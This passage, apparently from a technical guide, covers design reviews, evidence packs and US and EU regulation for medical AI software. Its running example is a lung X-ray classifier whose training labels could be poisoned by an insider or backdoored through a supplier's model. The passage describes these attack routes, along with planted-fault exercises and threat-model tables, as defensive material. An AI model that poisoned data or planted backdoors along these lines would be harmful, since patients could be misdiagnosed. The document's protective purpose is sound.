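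Finally, the team may have chosen the filter threshold after seeing the results. Suppose the engineers try ten thresholds, train a model with each, and keep the one with the highest sensitivity on the test set. Even if all ten models have a true sensitivity of 90%, the measured values will differ by chance. With 1,000 collapsed lungs in the test set, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, about half the margin of error calculated earlier. The highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winning threshold would appear to raise sensitivity to about 91.5%. This apparent gain would be smaller in practice because the ten models share a test set and most of their training data, but the reported figure would still be too high. Reviewers can check this by comparing the date the team recorded the threshold with the date of the first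 test results. If the threshold came later, the manufacturer needs a fresh test set.

### The evidence pack

Reviewers can only find such faults if they have the right documents, preferably several days before the meeting. The pack for the lung software should contain at least five items:

| Evidence | Contents | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Number of images by hospital, age group, scanner and label, and the rules for assigning labels | Which patient group depends most on one hospital, one person or one labelling program? |
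| Provenance log | Every change to an image or label, with its date, author and reason | Which differences between this version and the last have no adequate explanation? |
| List of removed records | Every record that the team left out, with the filter or person responsible and the reason | Which patient group lost the largest share of its records, and did a clinician look at them? |
| Threat model | Who could alter the data or the model, at which point, and which check should reveal it | Who could change 250 labels without a second person noticing? |
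| Subgroup results | Sensitivity and false alarms for each patient group, with the number of cases behind each figure | Which groups have too few verified cases to reveal a serious fault? |

The answers should be specific enough for the reviewers to act on. An answer about removed records, for example, should give the share removed from each patient group rather than only an overall figure, such as 1% of the images. If the filter removed 20% of the newborns' X-rays, the reviewers could refuse to let training continue until clinicians have examined those images.

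The five items are also more useful together. If the threat model lists a technician at the children's hospital who could alter labels unnoticed, the reviewers can use the provenance log to check how many newborn cases that hospital supplied, then see whether the subgroup test used images from anywhere else. No single document would show that the same technician could affect both the training and test labels.

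### How well reviews find faults

US law requires design controls, including reviews, because faulty device designs had reached patients. According to the FDA's inspection programme, Congress gave the agency authority over these controls in 1990 after findings that faulty design accounted for a significant proportion of device recalls. Those findings justify closer attention to design, but they don't measure how many of the faults a review would have caught.

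The 1997 guidance describes a small manufacturer that showed a new device to several surgeons on its advisory board, who all thought it was terrific. The company then invited two experienced operating room nurses to the final design review. The nurses, who would be the main users, disliked some of the features, and after further market research the company changed the design. The case shows that a reviewer with a different job can notice problems that others missed. However, it is a single success that the regulator chose as an illustration, and the guidance gives no count of reviews that missed something.

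Software engineers have measured a related practice, the inspection, in which several people read a document or piece of code closely and list its defects. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili, two software engineering researchers, put the share of defects that such peer reviews catch at about 60% in a 2001 summary of research on software defects. The usual measure is

detection rate = defects found by the inspection / all defects known by the end

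If an inspection finds 60 defects and later testing and use reveal another 40, the inspection's measured detection rate is 60%. But if another 50 defects are never found, the true rate is 40%. This overestimate would be worse for subtle poisoning, because false labels can stay hidden for years.

There are other reasons not to expect a design review of training data to detect 60% of defects. Code inspectors read the whole text they are judging, but design reviewers can't look at 100,000 X-rays in an afternoon. A competent reader can find a programming error by reading the code, whereas a false "not collapsed" label on a faint collapse may look correct even to a radiologist. Ordinary software defects are also mostly accidents that nobody has tried to make look normal. Detection rates from code inspections are more relevant to the parts of a design review that resemble an inspection, such as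 reading the two-page labelling protocol or the script that removes duplicates.

### Summaries, missing expertise and dependence on the team

The people who made the mistakes usually prepare the evidence pack. An engineer who overlooked the 250 changed labels will also leave them out of the summary, and a dishonest engineer can omit them on purpose. The reviewers may then approve a clear, well-organised evidence pack even though the data it describes are corrupted.

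They can reduce this problem by asking for raw records as well as summaries. For example, a reviewer could pick 20 entries at random from the list of removed images and compare the recorded reasons with the images themselves. If 10% of the reasons are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The reviewer, not the team, should draw the sample. Someone outside the team should export the provenance log directly from the system that stores it. Sampling works well for faults that affect many entries, but not for finding 250 altered images among 100,000.

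A second weakness is that reviewers may not know how data poisoning works. A radiologist will ask whether a label is correct and a quality manager will ask whether the procedure was followed, but perhaps neither will ask who could have changed the label. The manufacturer can invite a security specialist under clause 7.3.5, although the clause names no particular specialty. The FDA's 1997 guidance allows specialists either to take part in the review or to assess the design separately and send their observations to the reviewers. A separate assessment may suit a small company that hires a consultant for a day, but a specialist who attends the review can ask about a problem immediately, such as when the data engineer mentions a shared password.

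The security specialist also needs the clinicians to interpret changes to the data. A log may show that one account changed 250 labels on a Sunday night, which looks suspicious until a radiologist explains that she corrected them during a quiet shift. Another set of changes may look reasonable to the specialist but alarm a paediatric radiologist because it removes half the cases of collapsed lung in newborns.

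Even well-qualified reviewers can be reluctant to challenge the team. The FDA warns that designers become defensive when their reputation depends on how many faults the reviewers find, and that guests, often clinicians, hesitate to ask probing questions during a conflict they don't understand. It recommends setting goals and ground rules at the start and encouraging designers to discuss weaknesses, since they are likely to know them best. Written comments before the meeting would also help, because a visiting radiologist could then raise a concern without interrupting anyone. The FDA considers replacing the meeting with circulated documents suitable only for limited, well-defined issues.

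Companies can also fail to follow the basic review procedure. MedDeviceGuide, a website about device regulation, quotes an FDA warning letter to a manufacturer that held reviews only sporadically, did not identify the stage or information under review, and included no independent reviewer. That company would have needed to hold proper reviews before more security expertise could help much.

### Planting known faults

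A manufacturer can also plant known faults to test its whole process, not only a single tool such as confident learning. For the lung software, the exercise could work like this:

1. The quality manager and one data engineer make a copy of the dataset, with its own name and hash.
2. They plant 50 false labels in the copy, including ten on newborns, and keep a sealed list of them.
3. The usual staff run the filters, re-read the flagged images and prepare the evidence pack, without knowing which records are false.
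4. The reviewers examine the pack and record their concerns.
5. The quality manager opens the list and counts which faults each step caught.
6. The company deletes the copy and uses the hash to confirm that the real training set is unchanged.

Suppose the process finds 30 of the 50 planted labels. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 46% and 74%. The breakdown by patient age may be more useful than the total. If the staff found 28 of the 40 labels for older patients but only 2 of the 10 for newborns, the manufacturer knows to add clinical readings for newborns.

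The same exercise gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the staff also find 12 false labels that nobody planted, and they find real errors as easily as planted ones, the copy originally contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, of which eight remain. That assumption is doubtful for poisoning because a skilled attacker's records may be much harder to find than the planted ones, which would make the estimate too low.

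Planted false labels mainly test the filters and the clinicians. To test the design review itself, the quality manager has to plant faults in the decisions and documents, such as a version change without a reason, a test set from the same hospital as the suspect training data, or a threshold dated after the results. A review can hold only a few planted faults. Reviewers who detect 55% of such faults on average would still find all five in a set of five about one time in 20, so the manufacturer would have to combine several reviews before claiming a high detection rate.

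The staff should know that such exercises take place, but not when. If they find out about the practice only after an exercise, they may feel tricked, and the next review could become the kind of contest the FDA warns about. The manager should report the step at which a fault was missed without naming the employee.

The regulator may also see a poor result. The former US rule exempted internal audit reports from routine FDA inspection, but the new rule ended that exemption. Some commenters worried that reports would become less complete or less useful. The FDA replied that other regulators had never offered the exemption and that companies keep these records anyway. If the manufacturer documents the exercise as an internal audit, an inspector can read that its staff missed eight of the ten false labels on newborns. A company that fears this might plant only obvious faults, so the record should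 describe how the quality manager chose the faults and how hard they were to find.

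## What regulators and standards ask for

Clause 7.3.5 of ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to hold design reviews, but it does not list checks for training data. Laws, guidance documents and other standards supply some of the detail, though their legal force varies widely. In October 2026, the US text that deals most directly with data poisoning was still a draft, and the European duty to take measures against data poisoning would not apply to medical devices for almost two years.

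### Section 524B and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance

The binding US rule on device security is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to a cyberattack. A manufacturer that applies to market one must:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release;
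- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates and patches;
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

Section 524B does not mention training data. A technician could corrupt that data by altering X-rays at a hospital, without touching the finished device, and the statute leaves open whether the computers used for training count as "related systems". A bill of materials might list a purchased image model, but not the ten million pictures its supplier trained it on.

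The FDA explains how to meet these duties in its guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, published in 2023 and revised in 2025. The security objectives in the 2023 edition include authenticity (which covers integrity), authorisation and confidentiality. Poisoning violates integrity. FDA guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it means that something is recommended but not required.

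### Data management in the FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued in draft on 7 January 2025, makes more specific recommendations. The agency treats the model as part of the device's mechanism of action, so it wants applicants to explain the data behind the model. The table gives the recommendations most relevant to corrupted data.

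| Topic | What the manufacturer should describe | Fault in the lung software that the description could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Hospitals, dates, limitations of the data, and controls against human error | Most newborns' X-rays come from one hospital |
| Cleaning | Criteria for keeping or removing records, and the treatment of missing data | A filter removed many of the rare cases |
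| Reference standard (the best available evidence of each patient's true condition) | How the manufacturer established it, what the clinicians could see, and how far they disagreed | The labels come from reports that often omit a known collapse |
| Annotation | The annotators' expertise and instructions, and a plan for incorrect annotations | A labelling rule produces the same mistake every time |
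| Storage | Version control and security | Somebody changed 250 labels between two versions |
| Independence | How the manufacturer keeps test data away from the developers, and which sites the data come from | The test set repeats the false labels in the training set |

The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions, and that test data generally come from sites that supplied no development data. The maker of the lung software would therefore need test data from at least one hospital besides its 20.

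Under the draft, the manufacturer may improve the training set by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records, but it should process test data only in ways that reflect the data the device will receive in use. If it deleted every blurred X-ray from the test set, for instance, the measured sensitivity would be too high for a hospital where some images are blurred. This restriction doesn't apply to correcting a false test label, because the label is part of the reference standard and not an input to the device.

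These recommendations would give an FDA reviewer much of the evidence that a good design review also needs. However, they set no maximum error rate for labels, and the reviewer would mostly read the manufacturer's own account of the records, which omits any false label the manufacturer missed.

### Poisoning in the draft guidance

The cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft lists seven AI risks that a cyberattack could affect, starting with data poisoning. The FDA describes this as deliberately injecting false or maliciously modified data, which could affect medical diagnosis. The draft lists backdoors separately, under model bias, along with attacks that use skewed fine-tuning to amplify existing biases in pre-trained models.

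For poisoning, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider:

- validating, authenticating and cleansing data;
- anomaly detection and integrity checks, such as cryptographic hashes;
- adversarial training.

The first two suggestions correspond to provenance checks, re-reading and statistical filters. Adversarial training usually means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, paired with the correct answers. It mainly protects a finished device against misleading inputs and would not correct the false labels on newborns.

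The FDA also mentions differential privacy and secure multi-party computation as safeguards against forged data that introduces bias. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model, typically by adding random noise during training. This reduces the influence of a few false records, but also that of a few correct records from patients with a rare disease. The FDA asks applicants to explain how they handle the trade-off with accuracy. Secure multi-party computation lets hospitals train a joint model without revealing their data, but it has the same drawback for screening as federated learning.

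The draft's recommendations on testing are less well suited to poisoning. It recommends that the manufacturer explain how its cybersecurity tests address the risks associated with the model, and that the tests include, "at minimum", fuzz testing and penetration testing. A fuzz test feeds malformed input to the software to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. A damaged image file might crash the lung software, but random damage is very unlikely to reproduce an unknown trigger. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into the system. They might discover that an outsider could change labels on the manufacturer's server, but not that a hospital technician had already changed 250 labels before delivery.

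A manufacturer could therefore run both minimum tests competently and learn nothing about whether its model is corrupted. The broader request for an explanation is more useful because the FDA has just listed poisoning among the risks, so a reviewer could reasonably ask which test addresses it.

The FDA had not finalised the draft by early October 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency publishes if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. These priorities are goals, so the final version could come later, and it could differ from the draft. Once final, the guidance would still be a recommendation.

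### AAMI CR515 and the questions FDA reviewers ask

AAMI, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, is a US organisation that writes standards for medical technology. Its report CR515:2025 deals with security threats specific to devices that use machine learning. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by three of the law firm's regulatory specialists, CR515 describes 15 types of threat across the life of a model. The article names five groups:

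- poisoning of the training data or of the model's parameters;
- evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the finished model misclassifies it;
- model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about the training data from the model;
- interference with the model's output;
- attacks through the supply chain, such as a compromised machine-learning library.

Poisoning and supply chain attacks are the attack groups most relevant to corrupted training data. A threat model for the lung software based on these two groups would cover both the technician who changes labels and the supplier of the pre-trained image model.

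The FDA has recognised CR515, so manufacturers can cite it in their applications but do not have to follow it. It is a consensus report, a format AAMI uses to publish quickly. AAMI expected a fuller technical report to replace it eventually.

CR515 grew out of a workshop in late 2023. Pat Baird of Philips, who co-chaired AAMI's AI committee, recalled a demonstration in which researchers changed 13 pixels in a photograph of a cat and the software confidently called it a toaster. AAMI's account of the workshop presents this as data poisoning, but as described it was evasion, like the 3D-printed turtle, because the researchers changed a picture shown to a finished model. If a supplier offers to test a model for "poisoning" by altering test images, the manufacturer should therefore ask whether the test could reveal anything about the training data.

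The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data control and poisoning. Some of the questions surprised companies whose products never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm gives no count, and its clients may not be typical, since companies that receive difficult questions are more likely to call a lawyer. But its lawyers have direct experience of these applications, so their account is good evidence that at least some reviewers ask about poisoning before the draft guidance is final.

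### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules on data quality and on attacks. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices.

Article 10, in its 2024 wording, covers training, validation and testing data. The developer must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data and for recording their origin. The developer must also look for biases and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used.

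Article 10 sets no numerical limit on errors, and it applies whether labels are wrong by accident or by intent. Even if only 0.25% of all labels are false, a manufacturer that intends its software for newborns would find it hard to argue that its data have suitable properties for that group if the false labels are concentrated in data from newborns.

The AI Act defines "validation data" as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings (reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Data for the final independent evaluation are "testing data". AI developers use the terms in a similar way, but the FDA does not, so a company that sells in both the EU and the US should define "validation" at the top of its data plan.

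Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its fifth paragraph, the technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ones to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning).

The word "detect" matters most for the second line of defence. A manufacturer that only restricts access to its data has a preventive measure but no way to find false records from an authorised source. A manufacturer could use the words "where appropriate" to argue that detection is unnecessary, but that argument would be weak for the lung software, which depends on 20 outside hospitals and can harm patients without anyone noticing.

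The paragraph begins with a narrower duty to make the system resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. A hospital technician with a valid password might not fit that description. The later sentence on poisoning has no such restriction, so it is better read as including insiders. Under either reading, a manufacturer that plans only for outside hackers would miss the attackers Abtahi and colleagues focus on.

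### The EU device regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the MDR, already applies to medical software in the EU and sets out general safety and performance requirements in Annex I. Section 17 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management (including information security), verification and validation. They must also specify the IT security measures needed to run the software as intended. Section 18.8 requires protection, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop a device from working properly, but this does not cover a technician authorised to handle the records.

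None of these provisions mentions training data or poisoning, but "state of the art" can still cover both because its meaning changes as knowledge does. In 2017, few device manufacturers would have considered a search for backdoors part of normal development. Now that the EU has named data poisoning in the AI Act, a manufacturer would find it harder to claim that the risk was unknown. How much testing is now required is a matter of judgement, and a notified body (the independent organisation that assesses higher-risk devices in the EU) may disagree with the manufacturer.

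### When the AI Act applies to medical devices

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The lung software would also be high-risk, because the MDR puts software that informs diagnoses in class IIa or higher, and those classes need a notified body.

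In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the final act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). For medical devices that need a notified body, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The better-known date of 2 December 2027 is for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.

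The Act already requires companies to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. These could include teaching data engineers and radiologists about data poisoning, although the Act does not require that subject. Since 2 August 2026, people must also be told when they are interacting with an AI system, which matters for medical chatbots but does not help detect false training data.

The duties due to apply in 2028 may also be reduced before then. A new Article 2(13) allows the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 to be limited where other product laws, including the MDR, give equal or better protection. The limits must not lower the overall level of protection. The European Union added this option to spare manufacturers duplicate work. The Commission must set out the details in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027.

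The case for limiting the AI Act's duties on poisoning looks weak, because the MDR has general duties on software and security but nothing equivalent to Article 10's requirements for training data or Article 15's explicit reference to poisoning. The Commission could more easily cut duplicate paperwork in areas where the two laws overlap heavily, such as risk management. Manufacturers cannot know which duties it will limit until it publishes the delegated acts.

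The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would go further. It would amend the device regulations and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the list of product laws in Annex I to the AI Act. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 10 and 15 are not among them, so the EU would have to write any equivalent duties into device law. The proposal has no legal force, but the change is plausible because the Omnibus has already taken AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

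The manufacturer of the lung software has good reason to prepare for Articles 10 and 15 anyway. If it collected its X-rays in 2027 and first sold the software in the EU in September 2028, it would have to show where the data came from and how it cleaned them. It could rerun a statistical filter at any time, but it could not reconstruct label changes that it had not logged.

### Risk and security standards

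Standards are voluntary unless a law makes them binding, as the FDA did with ISO 13485. Manufacturers mostly follow them because regulators know them and accept them as evidence. Four are especially relevant:

- *ISO 14971* sets out how to identify a device's hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep the results in a risk management file. AAMI's companion document 34971 applies this process to machine learning, and the FDA recognised its first version in January 2023.
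- *AAMI SW96* describes a parallel process for security risks, from identifying threats and vulnerabilities to judging their effect on patients. CR515 supplements it with threats specific to machine learning.
- *IEC 62304* covers the software life cycle, including requirements, testing, version control and the handling of problems. Its 2006 edition, amended in 2015, has no separate process for training data, so a manufacturer has to decide for itself to put datasets under the same version control as code.
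- *IEC 81001-5-1* adds security work to that life cycle, such as threat modelling, vulnerability testing and penetration testing.

ISO 14971 and the security standards treat likelihood differently. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer assesses ordinary hazards by combining the probability of harm with its severity. It may estimate from past projects, for example, that a labelling program misreads one report in 200. Poisoning has no comparable history, because nobody has confirmed a case in a marketed medical device. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance therefore recommends judging security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The maker of the lung software cannot calculate the chance that a technician will alter 250 labels next year, but it can check whether one person could do so without a second person's approval.

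### Is adversarial testing mandatory?

Adversarial testing means attacking a system to see whether it fails. For poisoning, it would include the planted-label exercise and the search for backdoors described earlier.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the FDA's frameworks for medical devices focus on performance that drifts over time rather than on resistance to attack, and that the AI Act and the MDR also lack specific requirements for such resistance. They propose that regulators require adversarial testing, including tests for poisoning, both before and after a device reaches the market. Hogan Lovells, however, calls the FDA's draft and CR515 together a "comprehensive framework" and expects applications to include AI threat models and the results of fuzz and penetration tests.

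| Text | Binding on the lung software in October 2026? | Names data poisoning? | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes in the US, if it is a cyber device | No | No particular test |
| FDA draft guidance | No | Yes | Recommends fuzz and penetration tests, and an explanation of how testing fits the model's risks |
| AAMI CR515 | No | Yes | Advice on threat models and on reducing the risks |
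| MDR, Annex I | Yes in the EU | No | Verification and validation in general |
| AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | No, planned for August 2028 | Yes, in Article 15 | General testing before release, and measures to detect poisoning where appropriate |

Abtahi and colleagues are right about the wording, since no binding text in the table tells device manufacturers to carry out adversarial tests for poisoning. The AI Act supports their reading. Article 55 requires "adversarial testing" from companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", so the legislators knew the term but did not use it in Article 15. An AI medical adviser built on such a model might benefit from the model supplier's tests, but these need not cover the drugs and diseases that the adviser handles.

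The paper's description of the FDA's position was already incomplete when it came out in January 2026. It covers policies as of late 2025, but its references omit the draft guidance of January 2025, in which the FDA names poisoning and recommends controls against it. The AI Act also comes closer to the paper's demand than the paper suggests, since it requires measures to detect poisoning, and that duty is hard to meet without ever testing whether the measures work.

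The argument that existing law already covers adversarial testing starts from manufacturers' duty to manage the foreseeable risks of their devices, which applies under the MDR in Europe and through ISO 13485 in the United States. Poisoning is foreseeable because regulators and standards bodies have named it. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control is effective. If the manufacturer of the lung software lists a statistical filter as its control against poisoning, it has to show that the filter catches poisoned records, which would be hard to do without planting some as a test.

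This argument is sound, but a manufacturer can avoid its conclusion. It could judge the risk of poisoning acceptable without a filter, on the grounds that no case has been confirmed. It could name access control as its only measure and test that instead. It could also use a different method of risk management, since neither law requires ISO 14971. A specific requirement would rule out these options, which is the best reason for the change Abtahi and colleagues want.

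Hogan Lovells are probably right about US practice. When an FDA reviewer asks how a company tested for poisoning, the company needs a convincing answer to get its device on the market, whatever the status of the draft. But questions from individual reviewers are a less consistent safeguard than a rule, because one company may receive five and another none. The draft also sets no pass mark, so one manufacturer could answer with a detection rate for 50 planted labels and another with a penetration test of its server. The penetration test would not show how often staff find a false label on a newborn's X-ray.

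## A device design procedure with data and model checks

Regulators set no pass thresholds for tests that check for corrupted training data, so the manufacturer of the lung software has to choose its own. It should set them before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept a narrow failure.

The procedure in the table is an illustration based on the standards, and its numbers are examples. No regulator or standards body has issued it. ISO 13485 already requires design planning, design inputs, verification, validation and control of design changes. The procedure separates data acceptance from training because data faults are easiest to correct before a model is trained on them.

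| Stage | Check | Criterion fixed in advance | Record | Who decides | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Threat model of everyone who could change the data or the model | Every route meets at least one later check that the same person does not control | Data plan, threat model | Design review with an independent reviewer | Collect no data until the plan covers the route |
| Design inputs | Specification for each patient group | Sensitivity of at least 88% overall, at least 24 of 30 collapsed lungs found in newborns, false alarms on at most 10% of healthy lungs | Signed specification | Design review | Find more cases, or exclude the group from the intended use |
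| Data acceptance | Hashes, archive comparison, patient codes, duplicates, and blinded re-reading of 100 images per hospital and per age group | All hashes match, no patient is in two sets, and no group has more than 3 wrong labels in 100 | Dataset manifest, quarantine log | Data manager and a radiologist | Quarantine the batch and trace the errors |
| Training | Filters run by hospital, then model inspection | At most 71 flags per hospital, every flagged image resolved, no unexplained trigger | Training log with hashes of data, code and model | Lead engineer and a security specialist | Return to data acceptance |
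| Verification | Separate team runs the model on its own test set | All figures in the specification | Test report, including the number of attempts | Test team | Find the cause before another attempt |
| Validation | Emergency doctors read realistic cases with and without the software | Doctors miss fewer collapsed lungs with the software | Validation report | Clinical lead | Change the design or the instructions, then verify again |
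| Release | Final design review | Hash of the released model matches the verified one, and every risk entry has a signature | Risk management file, inventory of components | Head of quality | Do not release |
| Retraining | Data checks on the new batch, all model checks on the new model | Original criteria, and no meaningful loss against the first or the latest version | Change record | Same people as before | Record the failure and keep the current version |

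### How strict the criteria are

A good criterion will usually pass a sound model and fail a corrupted one. If the lung software truly finds 90% of collapsed lungs in newborns, it has about a 97% chance of finding at least 24 out of 30. If false labels have cut its sensitivity to 60%, the chance falls to about 1.7%.

The re-reading rule works similarly. A group with 1% of its labels wrong has a 98% chance of passing, which means showing no more than three errors in 100 readings. If all 250 false labels were on the 2,000 newborn X-rays, one in eight of those X-rays would be mislabelled. The newborn group would then pass less than 0.1% of the time if the readers recognised every error, and about 12% of the time if they recognised only half. Re-reading 100 images from each of 20 hospitals takes about 133 hours if two clinicians each spend two minutes on every image. The manufacturer needs a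 few more readings to reach 100 newborns.

The limit of 71 flags is three standard deviations above the 50 expected from a hospital with clean data. If a hospital exceeds the limit, someone reviews the flagged images.

### The frozen dataset and the quarantine log

When the data pass, the data manager writes a manifest, a file that lists each image's hash with its label, patient code and hospital. The manager then hashes the manifest, which gives the dataset version a single code. Before every run, the training program recalculates the hashes and stops if they differ from the approved ones. Someone outside the team keeps a copy of the approved code.

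Nobody edits a frozen version. If clinicians correct 30 labels in version 1.0, the data manager creates version 1.1 and keeps both.

Some filters need a trained model, so the manufacturer trains twice. It first uses version 1.0 of the dataset to train a screening model, which it never sells. The filters use that model to flag suspect images, clinicians resolve the flags, and the data manager freezes version 1.1 of the dataset for the final training run.

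Each flagged image gets an entry in the quarantine log. An entry might record that the neighbour filter flagged an image from hospital 7 on 3 March, that the patient was a newborn, that two clinicians confirmed the label, and that the data manager returned the image on 10 March. The manufacturer should also limit removals, for example to 5% of the images from any patient group. If the log shows that 12% of the newborn images have been removed, the team delays training until it has found replacements.

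### A test set that the engineers cannot see

The test team obtains its own X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation, and generally considers a single site inadequate. For the lung software, the team collects 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs from three hospitals, including 30 from newborns, along with several thousand X-rays without a collapse.

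The engineers hand over a model and receive only the counts for each patient group. They don't find out which images the model got wrong, because they could then adjust the model to fit those images.

Even with this precaution, each extra attempt raises the chance that an inadequate model passes. A model with a true sensitivity of 86% has about a 4% chance of reaching 88% on 1,000 cases. If the engineers submit five such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. The test team should therefore allow two or three attempts, then replace the test set.

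### When to train again from verified data

A retrained model needs every test again, which could delay the release by weeks. A team under pressure may prefer to fine-tune the suspect model and hope that the fault disappears. A rule written during planning removes that choice. The manufacturer discards the model and trains again from verified data if:

- an image or label in the frozen dataset has changed without an adequate explanation;
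- there is evidence that somebody deliberately altered even one record;
- clinicians find more than three wrong labels in 100 readings of any group after training;
- model inspection finds a trigger or shortcut that the team cannot trace to a harmless cause.

A record counts as verified if the file matches the hospital's original and either two blinded readings or the patient's later records confirm the label. Verifying all 100,000 images this way would take over 6,000 hours. The manufacturer therefore first excludes every record from the suspect source, such as everything one technician handled, and restores the images as clinicians confirm them.

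### An entry in the risk management file

In its draft, the FDA recommends that applications include a risk management file consisting of a plan, an assessment and a report. It also quotes its older statement that manufacturers should identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions. Corrupted training data is a fault condition, even though the software runs exactly as programmed.

This is what a complete entry for the lung software could look like:

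| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software reports "not collapsed" when a newborn's lung has collapsed |
| Sequence of events | A hospital technician changes 250 labels on newborns' X-rays before export. The manufacturer trains the model on them. A doctor relies on the result and delays treatment. |
| Harm | Lack of oxygen, which can cause brain injury or death |
| Severity | Critical, the highest of four levels |
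| Exploitability before controls | High, because routine access is enough |
| Controls | Comparison with a second hospital system; 100 blinded re-readings of newborns' X-rays; flag counts by hospital and patient group; a test on 30 collapsed lungs in newborns; an instruction that a doctor must read every X-ray |
| Evidence that the controls work | Staff found 8 of 10 false labels planted on newborns' X-rays |
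| Exploitability after controls | Low for 250 labels, medium for 75 |
| Remaining risk | About 75 false labels would have an even chance of passing the re-reading. The head of quality accepts this because the test on newborns is a further check, and requires a separate count of missed collapses in newborns after release. |

Companies are most likely to be careless when filling in the last two rows. A reviewer would learn nothing from an entry such as "Risk reduced to an acceptable level". A reviewer can check the figure of 75, which is 3.75% of 2,000 newborn X-rays. On average, 100 readings would include between three and four of the 75, right at the limit. Those 75 labels would corrupt 15% of the software's 500 examples of collapsed lungs in newborns.

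The instruction to read every X-ray is the weakest control in the entry, because doctors may come to trust software that is usually right, and a doctor in a busy emergency department may look at the software's result before the X-ray. The manufacturer can strengthen the instruction by stating how few newborns it tested the software on. The FDA gives a similar example in its draft, where users might benefit from knowing that a training set included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease.

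### Exploitability instead of probability

The entry gives no probability that a technician will alter the labels, though an entry for a component failure would. If 3 in 10,000 batteries of a certain type failed last year, the manufacturer can expect roughly the same rate next year. Past tampering doesn't support the same kind of estimate, because a technician can know about the controls and choose a moment when nobody is looking.

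An attacker can adapt to the checks and can appear without warning. A technician who learns that clinicians re-read 100 newborn X-rays may alter 50 labels instead of 250 to avoid detection. One grievance can turn a hospital that was safe for 20 years into a source of false data, and its record would not have predicted the change.

The lack of confirmed cases does not show how often poisoning occurs either. If 1,016 comparable batteries were tested and none failed, the failure rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number tested. The same calculation would be meaningless for the 1,016 medical AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024, because it would require every device to have been tested for poisoning and little-known devices to be as likely to be targeted as famous ones.

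In *An Evaluation of Risk Management Standards and Frameworks for Assuring Data Security*, Jayaneththi, Mc Caffery and Regan compare ISO 14971, which requires a probability of harm, with AAMI TIR57, a guide to security risks in medical devices. Under TIR57, a manufacturer combines the severity of the impact with the likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability. In practice, the manufacturer has to judge this likelihood from how easy the attack would be. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software companies use to rate security flaws, includes an exploitability score that depends on factors such as the privileges an attacker needs.

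For the lung software, a simple rating could use three questions:

| Route | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Independent check on the way | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital technician relabels newborns' X-rays | Routine | Basic radiology | None before export | High |
| Outsider changes labels on the manufacturer's server | Stolen account | How the manufacturer stores labels | Hashes in the manifest | Medium |
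| Supplier's employee plants a backdoor in a purchased model | Supplier's training system | Machine learning | Only the supplier's own review | Medium |

The manufacturer can observe and change everything in this table. If the hospital requires a second person to approve label changes, the first row drops to medium, although the technician's motives stay the same.

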